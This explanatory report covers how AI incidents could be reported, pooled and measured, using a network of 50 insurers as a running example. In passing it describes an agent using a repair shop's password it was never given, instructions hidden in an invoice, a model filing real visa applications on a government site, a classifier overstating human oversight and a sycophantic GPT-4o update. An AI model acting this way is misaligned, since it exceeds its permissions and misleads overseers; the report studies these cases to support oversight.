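The other 49 insurers could benefit without learning who had the incident. SAFE's analysts would look for the same failure in other members' reports and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation suggests SAFE could also publish reusable tests, reference configurations and detection rules. After the repair shop incident, for example, it might publish a rule that flags any agent using a password its operator did not give it.

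It is less clear why a company would report. SAFE offers no formal safe harbor, and the public report due within 30 days would make it hard for a member to stay anonymous. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But Nvidia helped write the proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents, were not members of the alliance when the proposal appeared.

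The draft recommends neutral governance, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls SAFE's findings. That would matter to deployers because several of the drafters sell security products and might gain from recommendations that favor them. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists SAFE as a current request for comments, so it appears to still be a proposal.

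### Federal guidance on control incidents

The US government has its own plans for collecting reports. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA handles electronic intelligence and security, and CISA runs the indicator-sharing service described earlier. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, but note that some may also apply to deployers.

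The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the organization. A near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

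"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If a claimant hid instructions in a repair invoice and the insurer's agent obeyed them, the agencies would not treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The actions of the agent that used a repair shop's password on its own initiative would probably qualify. If the insurer found that the agent could have reached the shop's system through a connection someone had left open, that might be a near miss.

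The definition covers more than hacking. In another test, an Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice version of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks very much like a control incident, although the model did not break into anything.

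Three of the ten practices concern reporting. They advise organizations to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Another recommends a way for outsiders to report incidents to the organization, which could help when the victim notices first. Hoefer writes that the guidance also creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. These channels could fill a gap, because no near-miss system for AI is widely used yet.

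The leaders of a new White House task force have used stronger language, warning AI companies that "delayed notification" will not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) The task force has assigned Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report a problem.

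The task force is also working from a nonbinding accord that several leading AI companies signed in September. On December 3, it agreed with company leaders on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report cyberattacks that use AI. These organizations probably deploy AI themselves, but the discussion was about attacks on them, not failures of their own tools.

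### What frontier developers tell one another

Some developers already share information privately. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information the agreement covers.

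| What members may share | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws | Ways around a model's safeguards, or poisoned training data |
| Threats | Groups trying to steal or manipulate a model, and their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously |

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their safeguards, testing their models or planning for incidents. The forum says its legal and technical arrangements also protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. These limits make it easier for a company to tell its rivals about a weakness in its own product.

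Frontier Model Forum members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols under the agreement, according to the forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum reports that this information has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no figures that outsiders could check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the advocacy group's assessment of AI companies, found the details of how the agreement works in practice unclear.

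An insurer would learn nothing directly from this exchange. It might benefit if a developer used a rival's warning to fix the model behind the insurer's claims tool, but it would probably not know that the flaw had existed or which past summaries to check. The forum plans to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and wants to build channels to governments and other parties.

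People outside these companies have trouble spreading a warning. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* introduces a reporting system called FLARE-AI. Its creators found that developers often keep several inboxes for different kinds of reports, that experienced researchers may not know where to send one, and that reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't get the report to another any faster. An insurer that found a flaw in its tool might therefore have to separately contact the vendor, the developer of the underlying model and any other developer with a similar model.

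### Plans for an AI ISAC

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI could reach more deployers. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI center and the White House's cyber office to set one up. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the center would promote the sharing of information about AI security threats.

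Progress has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July, the White House announced a separate group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

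In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the industry's existing center for information technology companies, argues for using existing centers rather than creating a new body. One advantage is that an insurer could get AI alerts through a center it already belongs to, with agreements and software in place. CISA has also offered a voluntary process since January 2025, when it published a playbook for sharing AI cybersecurity information with government and industry partners (CISA, 2025).

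A new center could specialize in AI and bring developers and deployers together, but it would still need members willing to contribute. Either approach would probably exclude ordinary malfunctions, such as a missing fact in a claims summary, because of its emphasis on security threats.

### What the law requires

Several laws make some reports compulsory. The table is based on Fischer and Presta's comparison.

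| | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act and SB 315 | AI Act |
| In effect | Yes | From the beginning of 2027 | Yes |
| Who must report | Frontier AI developers | Frontier AI developers | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Incidents under essentially the same definition as California's | Serious incidents |
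| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

New York and Illinois will require developers to report incidents much faster than California does, but only for the same narrow class of events. If the developer did not have to report the Hugging Face breach, a shorter deadline would have made no difference.

The EU's definition may not cover the breach either. It refers to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The case may help settle which events a company has to report to the office and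 in how much detail.

These laws do little to pass on what a government learns. From 2027, California's emergency services office must produce an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary could show which kinds of incidents occur, but it would arrive too late to warn anyone about a current model. GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry or to let independent outsiders investigate.

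The reporting duties in the table also fall only on developers. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting has to cover more than frontier models, because less capable open models can also cause serious incidents. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many for finance and business operations. When a company runs an open model on its own servers, the model's developer may never learn of an incident, so a law that applies only to developers is unlikely to produce a report.

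### How much to make compulsory

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations for changing these rules. They would make reporting mandatory for near misses, and for incidents during training, testing and a developer's internal use. The Hugging Face breach took place during testing. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would also lead to an independent investigation.

Two of the recommendations on evidence are that governments specify which data developers must preserve, and that they require more reliable ways to identify the agent responsible for an action. Without such identification, a repair shop that found an intruder in its billing system might not be able to tell whether it was an agent or, if so, whose.

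GovAI also wants governments to pilot safe harbors that encourage early and candid reports. After an incident, developers would have to plan a fix, someone would check that they had carried it out, and the lessons would go to the whole industry. That follow-up is needed because warnings can go unheeded, as they did for years before the collision over the Potomac.

Frontier developers want a narrower reporting mandate. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that the serious ones would be hard to find, and that companies would interpret vague terms differently, making the data difficult to compare. It wants companies to report near misses mainly through voluntary channels. It also warns that companies will share less in those channels if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report, and that short deadlines can force them to report an incident before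 they understand its cause.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, made similar objections in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). He said sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and might not produce useful information, and that reports could lead to lawsuits. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. In the same article, Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed mandatory reports for events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary reports for near misses and operational failures.

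The forum's members have an interest in a narrow rule because they would be among the companies with the most to report. Its worry about useless reports is still reasonable, since many of CISA's cyber indicators came with too little context to use. A large number of reports need not be a problem in itself, though, because NASA's analysts read every report that pilots send.

Mandatory reporting makes most sense when an agent enters someone else's system. Such incidents are fairly easy to define, and the victim needs to know about them quickly. Requiring a short first notice and allowing more time for the explanation, as SAFE's draft does, would answer the forum's objection about deadlines. Near misses are harder to define, and a company could avoid finding them by not looking, so they probably need protections that make people want to report them.

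An older paper, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), proposed that Congress create a voluntary reporting hub, probably at NIST, which does not punish companies. To reward reporting, the hub could give contributors earlier or more complete access to its data if they let it share a redacted, anonymous version of their reports. The paper estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

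Disagreement about mandates can obscure the support for some form of sharing. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked possible improvements to AI security. They ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The group was small, and its members were judging security, not the everyday reliability of AI tools.

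### Striking events without a denominator

All these schemes start with a striking event, such as an escaped agent, a stolen password or a new way around a model's safeguards. As their sponsors describe them, none collects the number of times that agents ran without trouble, so a deployer could easily misread the results. For example, SAFE might receive 12 incident reports about an agent that had carried out 60 million tasks and three about an agent that had carried out three million. The second agent would have fewer reports but five times the reported rate, at 1 per million tasks compared with 0.2.

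Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database made the same point to Bloomberg Government, saying that customers trust aviation more because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. The article also reports that AI incidents in the OECD's database rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. This is another count that isn't adjusted for how much AI was used.

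None of the schemes sends a common query to its members' routine records either. The searches that followed the Hugging Face breach came closest, because developers found incidents that nobody had reported. But each company could decide what to search for and reveal, so their combined findings would not give an incident rate.

SAFE could add such a query without collecting much more data. It already plans to have members preserve agent records after an incident, and it might publish detection rules. If members also kept those records for ordinary runs, each of the 50 insurers could apply the rule about unauthorized passwords to its own logs and report how many runs it searched and how many matches it found. The insurers would have to check the matches, since staff might have given the agent some of those passwords. If each insurer searched 40,000 runs and they confirmed six matches in total,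 the rate would be three per million runs.

Even this would not help with the failure the insurers started with, a tool leaving a fact out of a summary. The tool has not entered anyone's system or escaped its operator's control, so the omission falls outside SAFE's reporting rules, the federal definition of a control incident and the developers' agreement, and the laws would not normally require a report either. The Future Society's voluntary category of operational failures could include it, and so perhaps could the hub that Croxton and colleagues proposed, but both would depend on an examiner noticing the omission.

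## What AI deployers would have to record

A network would have to query its members' ordinary records to catch omitted facts that no examiner notices, and those records would need to contain the right information in the same form. Sentinel fails far more often because a data field is missing than because it has too few patients, and AI deployers have no billing codes to start from. The table sets out a minimum common data model for the 50 insurers.

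| Field | Why the network needs it | Who knows it best |
|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version | To link a failure to a particular release | Developer |
| Configuration and tools | The fault may lie in the instructions, or in the software that turns scans into text | Deployer or vendor |
| Type of task and input | To compare similar work with similar work | Deployer |
| Number of uses | To turn a count into a rate | Developer if it hosts the model, otherwise deployer |
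| Detected failure | To count the same thing everywhere | Deployer |
| Severity | To separate near misses from harm | Deployer |
| How someone detected it | To tell more failures from more checking | Deployer |
| Later outcome | To confirm the failure and learn what it cost | Deployer, or nobody |

Software can log the version, configuration, task and number of uses for every summary, good or bad. Staff would have to write a description only when they found a failure. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most kinds of AI harm, data on use either do not exist or are not public, so the number of uses may be the most valuable field in the table.

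The insurers would also have to agree on what counts as one use. That is easy when an AI writes a summary but harder when it works as an agent. If an agent takes 40 steps to handle each claim and fails on one claim in 1,000, its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 per claim but 1 in 40,000 per step.

Investigators need more detail than this. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organizations also keep inputs, outputs, settings and a dated record of every change to the system. Each insurer could keep that material in its own systems and put only the coded fields in the common table. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that an organization that keeps less personal data to protect privacy may be unable to trace what went wrong.

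### One accident in two companies' records

Suppose two cars collide at a junction, and the drivers have different insurers. Both companies receive the same scanned police report, which mentions on its second page that the traffic light was broken. Both use the same summarizing tool, and it leaves out the traffic light both times. At Insurer A, nobody notices, and the company rejects its driver's claim. At Insurer B, an examiner sees the omission and corrects it. Their own records might look like this:

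| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the record is | Appeals system | IT help desk |
| Date | June 2 | March 12 |
| Tool | Not recorded | "AI summary" |
| Description | "Overturned after second look at police report" | "Summary incomplete, fixed by hand" |
| Importance | "Complaint upheld" | "Low priority" |

A search for omitted facts would find neither entry, and nothing in them suggests that the two companies had the same problem. The similarity is obvious when both entries are written in the common form.

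| Field | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Date of summary | March 10 | March 11 |
| Model and version | Model M, February 20 release | Model M, February 20 release |
| Configuration and tools | Instructions 7, scan reader 2.1 | Instructions 4, scan reader 2.1 |
| Task and input | Car claim, scanned attachment | Car claim, scanned attachment |
| Uses that week, same setup and task | 19 | 21 |
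| Failure | Decisive fact omitted | Decisive fact omitted |
| Severity | Wrong decision | Caught before decision |
| How detected | Customer's appeal | Examiner |
| Later outcome | Reversed June 2 | Correct decision March 20 |

The insurers gave the tool different instructions but used the same model and scan reader, so an investigator would probably start with those two components. The common form also shows that one omission was an incident and the other a near miss.

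According to Sidhu and colleagues, it is an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or several. For the insurers, the safest answer is to record two failures and mark them as linked. The record would then show that the tool failed twice in 40 uses and that the failures were not independent.

### Fields that are hard to fill in

The model version can be hard to record because developers sometimes change a model without changing its name, and a log that contains only the name would not show the change. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from April 2025, when OpenAI quietly updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI reversed the change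 about a week later.

The simplest remedy is for developers to attach an identifier to every answer and change it with every update, however small. Until they do, a deployer can record the exact time of each use and match it later to whatever the developer discloses about its updates. The deployer can also run the same few dozen test files every day. A sudden change in the answers would suggest an update, though such a small test set would be very unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

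People may also disagree about whether something is a failure. One examiner might think the broken traffic light was decisive, while another thinks the driver was at fault anyway. The insurers would need a written definition with worked examples, and two people should judge a sample of cases separately to see how often they agree. It also helps to record what happened before interpreting it, because people can agree more easily that "the summary did not mention the traffic light" than that "the summary was inadequate". On Sidhu and colleagues' proposed report form, people describe what the system visibly did and leave the causes for a later question.

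Outcomes can take months to appear. If half of all wrong decisions are discovered within three months, a version released three months ago will seem at most half as dangerous as an equally bad version whose summaries are all more than a year old. The network should therefore compare versions after the same length of time, and record "not yet known" separately from "no problem found". Some outcomes never reach the insurer, because the claimant gives up or complains to someone else.

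Small companies may keep no usable records. Suppose 200 small insurance brokers also use the tool, each for 500 files a year. Together they would add 100,000 summaries a year to the network, but each could expect only one failure every 200 years, too few to justify building a logging system. The vendor could count uses and record versions for them, and add a button for reporting a bad summary. Including small companies is worth the extra effort because they may have nobody to double-check the tool's work, so its mistakes could do more harm there.

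### When the grader makes more mistakes than the tool

No insurer will pay people to reread every file, so the network would probably use a language model to compare each summary with its file and flag omissions. The grader's sensitivity (the share of bad summaries it flags) and false-alarm rate (the share of good summaries it flags) describe how well it works.

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and, like the imprecise search described earlier, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If 10 of a year's million summaries are bad, the grader flags about 1,009, of which only nine are bad, because its false-alarm rate is 100 times the failure rate it is supposed to measure.

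Statisticians have had a correction for this since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rearranged for a failure rate, it is:

*true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)*

For the insurers, this gives (0.001009 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or about 10 in a million, which is correct. But it works only because in the example they know the false-alarm rate exactly. If the real rate were 0.11% and they still believed it was 0.1%, the formula would give 121 failures in a million instead of 10. If the real rate were 0.09%, they would get a negative number.

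The usual way to measure a grader's errors is to have people label a sample of cases. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labeled cases give a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That may be adequate for scoring a chatbot's answers, but the insurers are trying to measure a rate of 0.001%. By the paper's variance formula, people would have to check about 49 million good summaries to bring the standard error from this source down to five failures per million.

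The insurers could solve this with much less work by having people read every summary the grader flags, as vaccine researchers read medical charts after an alert. The 1,009 flagged summaries come to about 20 a year for each insurer. The readers would discard the false alarms and confirm nine failures, and dividing nine by the grader's sensitivity of 90% would give the correct total of 10. To estimate the sensitivity, the insurers could delete important facts from some good summaries and check how many of those summaries the grader flags, though real omissions may be harder to spot than planted ones.

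Reading the flagged files matters most when the insurers compare two versions of the tool. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying one estimate of a grader's error rates to two models can bias the comparison if the actual rates differ between them. If an update made the summaries longer and the grader's false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, the grader would flag about 100 more summaries a year even though the tool was no worse, while a real doubling of the tool's failure rate would add only nine.

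### The developer as a hub

A developer that hosts a model already has traffic from many deployers in one place, with the version and number of uses attached. Anthropic built a system called Clio to study such traffic without having people read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*:

1. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details.
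2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and description for each cluster.
4. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any description that still contains private information.
5. The system arranges the remaining clusters into broad and narrow categories, which analysts can browse.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio can find patterns that aren't visible in a single conversation. For example, many accounts had requested search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Clio grouped their requests. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

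The method is poorly suited to the insurers' problem. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for identifying rare patterns. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of Clio's privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. Ten omitted facts a year would fall well below that, even if a model could recognize them. Anthropic does not apply the minimum in its own safety investigations, but only a few authorized staff can see those results. The published results excluded business customers. Even the safety work excludes customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data, and an insurer with sensitive files might well want such a contract.

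Anthropic has since studied some business traffic in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed 998,481 actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface on behalf of thousands of customers. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. Few deployers could produce an overview this broad, but the study also shows that a developer can see little of what happens after an action. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered took place, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were safety tests. In Insurer A's traffic, it would see a fluent summary but not the appeal three months later.

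A developer also can't see how its rivals' models are used, or how people use copies that run on their own machines. If the insurers switched from one company's model to another's, neither developer could tell whether the failure rate had changed.

Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, because its staff chose what to measure and publish about its own product, and Claude did the classifying. When staff checked the classifications, they found that Claude often reported human involvement where there was none, which makes the agents look better supervised than they were. Anthropic disclosed this, but privacy rules prevented even its own researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, and outsiders have less access still. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives developers a reason to keep usage data private.

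The developer would be more useful as one source among several. It could supply data on versions and counts, while the insurers supplied data on failures and outcomes. A neutral body could connect the two using the reference numbers suggested earlier, and the insurers could also check the developer's figures against their own.

### Standard forms for reporting

Most proposals to standardize AI incident data concern reports written after a failure. The broadest comes from the OECD. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collects 88 possible criteria from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls, and reduces them to 29.

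Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The system's name and version and the date are optional, so a complete report could omit which product failed and when. This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a claimant may not know which model an insurer uses. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more of the criteria mandatory.

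The form has no field for the number of uses. The closest field is "breadth of deployment", whose options range from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. That could help a regulator decide which report to read first, but nobody could calculate a failure rate from it.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a stricter form that requires the model's name and version. Reporters can mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and can send follow-up reports under the same reference number. These options would suit Insurer A, which could not have known the outcome in March. The form asks how many people the incident affected, but it also has no field for the total number of uses.

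An incident form may be the wrong place to record the number of uses, because the form describes one event and the count also has to cover all the weeks without incidents. The insurers would need to send the two kinds of data separately, with the same names for versions and tasks in both.

Governments could help settle those names. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, AI Incident Database founder McGregor listed common data fields among the agency's possible next steps. He also pointed out that governments use a great deal of AI, so they have their own reasons to collect reports of failures. They could write the fields into their contracts with AI suppliers without waiting for a new law.

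### Reports from the people who use the tool

Dai and colleagues want to collect reports from anyone an AI system affects, including people who do not work for the deployer. They call this aggregated individual reporting. People describe their experiences with a particular system, and an administrator combines the reports over time and acts when a pattern appears. The administrator can be the developer, an organization that uses the system, or an outside body. They know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

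News-based incident databases cover every kind of AI system, so they seldom have enough entries on one product to show how it behaves. Social media posts sometimes do show this, as they did with GPT-4o, but mainly for faults that affect many people and are entertaining to post about. They are unlikely to reveal a fault like an omitted traffic light, which would affect few people and wouldn't make an entertaining post.

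In one of their examples, which would suit the insurers well, a hospital collects staff reports about an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. Each report includes the tool's text and the history of staff edits to it. The hospital might learn from these reports, for instance, that the tool often makes mistakes with drugs that patients must take on a schedule. It could then warn its clinicians and tell the developer.

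The insurers could collect the edits even when nobody files a report. The software could save each summary before and after editing, and count how often examiners add a fact from the file and how many summaries nobody changes. Most edits would be trivial, so someone would still have to sort them, but the records would contain many more near misses than a reporting form could collect. The insurers would still depend on appeals to find omissions that examiners miss.

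### Does monitoring lead to compliance?

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) appears to show that deployers who monitor their own systems do much better at meeting their obligations. Mumtaz et al. used software to search reports of 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database for evidence that companies had followed rules such as Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release.

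Organizations detected 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, and 87.5% of these counted as fully or partly compliant with the Act. Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders revealed the remaining 456, and only 5.3% of those counted as compliant.

The gap follows partly from how compliance was defined. The software judged whether a company had complied with Article 72 from how the incident was detected and from keywords about monitoring, so finding a problem through its own monitoring counted as evidence that a company had complied. The study reports that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a significance test cannot correct for using the same information on both sides of a comparison.

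The study's results for a voluntary US framework are probably more informative, because the scoring also covered actions such as withdrawing a system or disclosing the problem. Under this framework, 95.8% of the internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, compared with 58.1% of the others. The gap is much smaller, and some of it may be circular too, since monitoring counted towards this score.

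Mumtaz and colleagues warn that 24 incidents is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. Problems that companies find and fix quietly rarely reach a public database, so nobody can tell from the figures how many failures monitoring catches. Nobody has yet checked the automated coding against expert judgment. The sample also starts in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act, so a "non-compliant" label often cannot mean that a company broke the law.

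A fairer test would record how each incident was discovered, then have reviewers who did not know this judge whether the company warned those affected and fixed the fault. The insurers could run this test on their own records if they kept the method of detection in a separate field from the company's response.

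## Combining results without exposing records

Once the 50 insurers record their failures the same way, they can pool the results. But even a plain count can reveal things they want to keep private.

| What could leak | How | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Prompts, logs or claims files leave the company, or a count of one points to a particular claimant | Running queries locally, withholding small counts, adding random noise |
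| A company's failure rate | Someone sees one insurer's failures beside its number of summaries | Masking or encrypting each insurer's numbers so that only the total is readable |
| A company's volume of business | The number of summaries shows how many claims the insurer handles | The same masking or encryption |

NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* uses the term "input privacy" for hiding each member's contribution from whoever adds the contributions together. The combined result may still be unsafe to publish, so the carmakers' partnership PARTS reports on a class of vehicle only if at least three companies supplied data.

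### Local queries and hidden counts

In a local query, the claims files stay where they are. *A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis* (Her, Malenfant and colleagues, 2018) describes how members of the drug-safety network Sentinel can catch problems by reviewing the program before they run it and the results before they send them. The main burden is staff time. Members do not have to trust the coordinating center with their files, but the center sees each insurer's failures and number of summaries.

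Small-cell suppression means withholding any count below a set number. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) explains that researchers using US Medicare and Medicaid data may not show a count from 1 to 10, or anything that lets a reader work one out. In one example, a table divides 2,690 patients by age, and only six are 85 or older. If the researcher blanks only that cell, a reader can recover the count by subtracting the other four groups from the total. The researcher has to blank a second cell too, or merge the two oldest groups.

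When failures are rare, suppressing small counts can hide even a doubling of the failure rate. Each of the 50 insurers expects 0.2 failures in a normal year and 0.4 after an update that doubles the rate, so it has almost no chance of reaching 11. A rule that hides every count under 11 would therefore hide all 50 counts, and the center could not tell a year with 10 failures from a year with 20.

The Medicare rule is slightly looser because it allows zeros. In a normal year about 41 insurers would report zero and nine would leave a blank. After the update about 16 would leave a blank, so the center could count blanks instead of failures. An alarm set at 15 blanks would detect the doubling 72% of the time, compared with 84% for an alarm based on the full counts. But this works only because the center learns from each blank that a particular insurer had at least one failure, which is what the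 insurer wanted to hide.

The insurers would do better to add their counts first and apply the rule to the total. Their alarm goes off at 16 failures, a total high enough to release. They would then need a way to add up their counts without anyone seeing the individual counts.

### Distributed regression

Analysts also cannot tell from a total whether the update made the tool worse or the insurers received more difficult files that year. Regression can help separate the two by estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Analysts normally run it on a single table of individual records, but many regressions can be calculated from sums alone.

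For example, the insurers might want to know how much longer examiners spend correcting a summary for each extra page in the file. If x is the number of pages, y is the minutes spent and n is the number of files, the slope of the best-fitting line is:

*slope = (n × Σxy − Σx × Σy) ÷ (n × Σx² − (Σx)²)*

The symbol Σ means the sum over all files. Each insurer can work out n and the four sums from its own files, and the center can then add up the insurers' results. The slope is the same as if all the files were in one place.

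When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a summary omitted a fact, the calculation takes several exchanges. The center sends out a first guess at the answer, each member uses its records to calculate a correction, and the center combines the corrections into a new guess. They repeat this until the guess stops changing.

Her, Malenfant and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks*, tested the method at three Sentinel partners. They compared two kinds of weight-loss surgery in 5,452 patients, adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses and several more factors. For the test, the partners also sent in de-identified patient records so the researchers could run an ordinary regression on the pooled data. The two sets of estimates differed by no more than a few trillionths. The slowest of the three types of regression they tried took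 17 minutes, most of it spent transferring files.

The preparation takes much longer than that, because the partners need matching records first. Most Sentinel partners were also unwilling to install new software, so the researchers built the system from programs the partners already had.

Members have to trust the center not to share their sums or try to work out individual records from them. Her and colleagues warn that the risk of identifying someone is not zero, especially when a record has an uncommon attribute. If only one of an insurer's claims involved a boat, for instance, the sum of its boat claims is that claim. Distributed regression also can't make up for a lack of failures. With only 10 failures in a year, the insurers could not reliably separate the effects of many factors even if they combined all their files.

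### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of members' numbers without revealing any member's own number. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version designed at Google for phones. Three insurers could apply the basic idea with simple arithmetic.

Insurers X, Y and Z had zero, one and two failures. Each pair privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One insurer in the pair adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. They do the arithmetic as if on a clock with 100 hours, so −83 becomes 17.

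| | True count | Mask shared by X and Y | Mask shared by X and Z | Mask shared by Y and Z | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | +41 | +17 | | 58 |
| Y | 1 | −41 | | +68 | 28 |
| Z | 2 | | −17 | −68 | 17 |

The center adds 58, 28 and 17 to get 103, which is 3 on this clock, the correct total. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Because the masks are random, the center can't learn anything about X's count from the number 58. Real systems use a larger clock. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses one with about 4.3 billion hours for hospitals' recordings of brain activity.

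The simple version fails if a member drops out. If Y's server crashes before it replies, the center gets 58 + 17 = 75 instead of 2. To prevent this, each insurer splits the key to its masks into pieces beforehand and gives one to each of the other members. If Y drops out, the others can send the center enough pieces to rebuild Y's masks and remove them from the total.

That would also let the center unmask Y's answer if it was only late. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each member add a second, private mask, which is also split into pieces. The other members will release pieces of Y's shared masks or of its private mask, but never both. This is safe only if more than half of the members finish, or about two-thirds if the center might lie about who dropped out.

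The overhead is small for a network of this size. By the paper's formula, each of the 50 insurers would transfer about 11 kilobytes to add up a few counts. Pairing every member with every other adds much more overhead in very large groups. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each member exchanges masks with only a few others.

Members don't have to trust the center with their numbers, but they do have to trust one another not to collude. If X and Z share their counts with each other, they can subtract both from the total and learn Y's. In a group of 50, the other 49 would all have to collude to learn one member's count.

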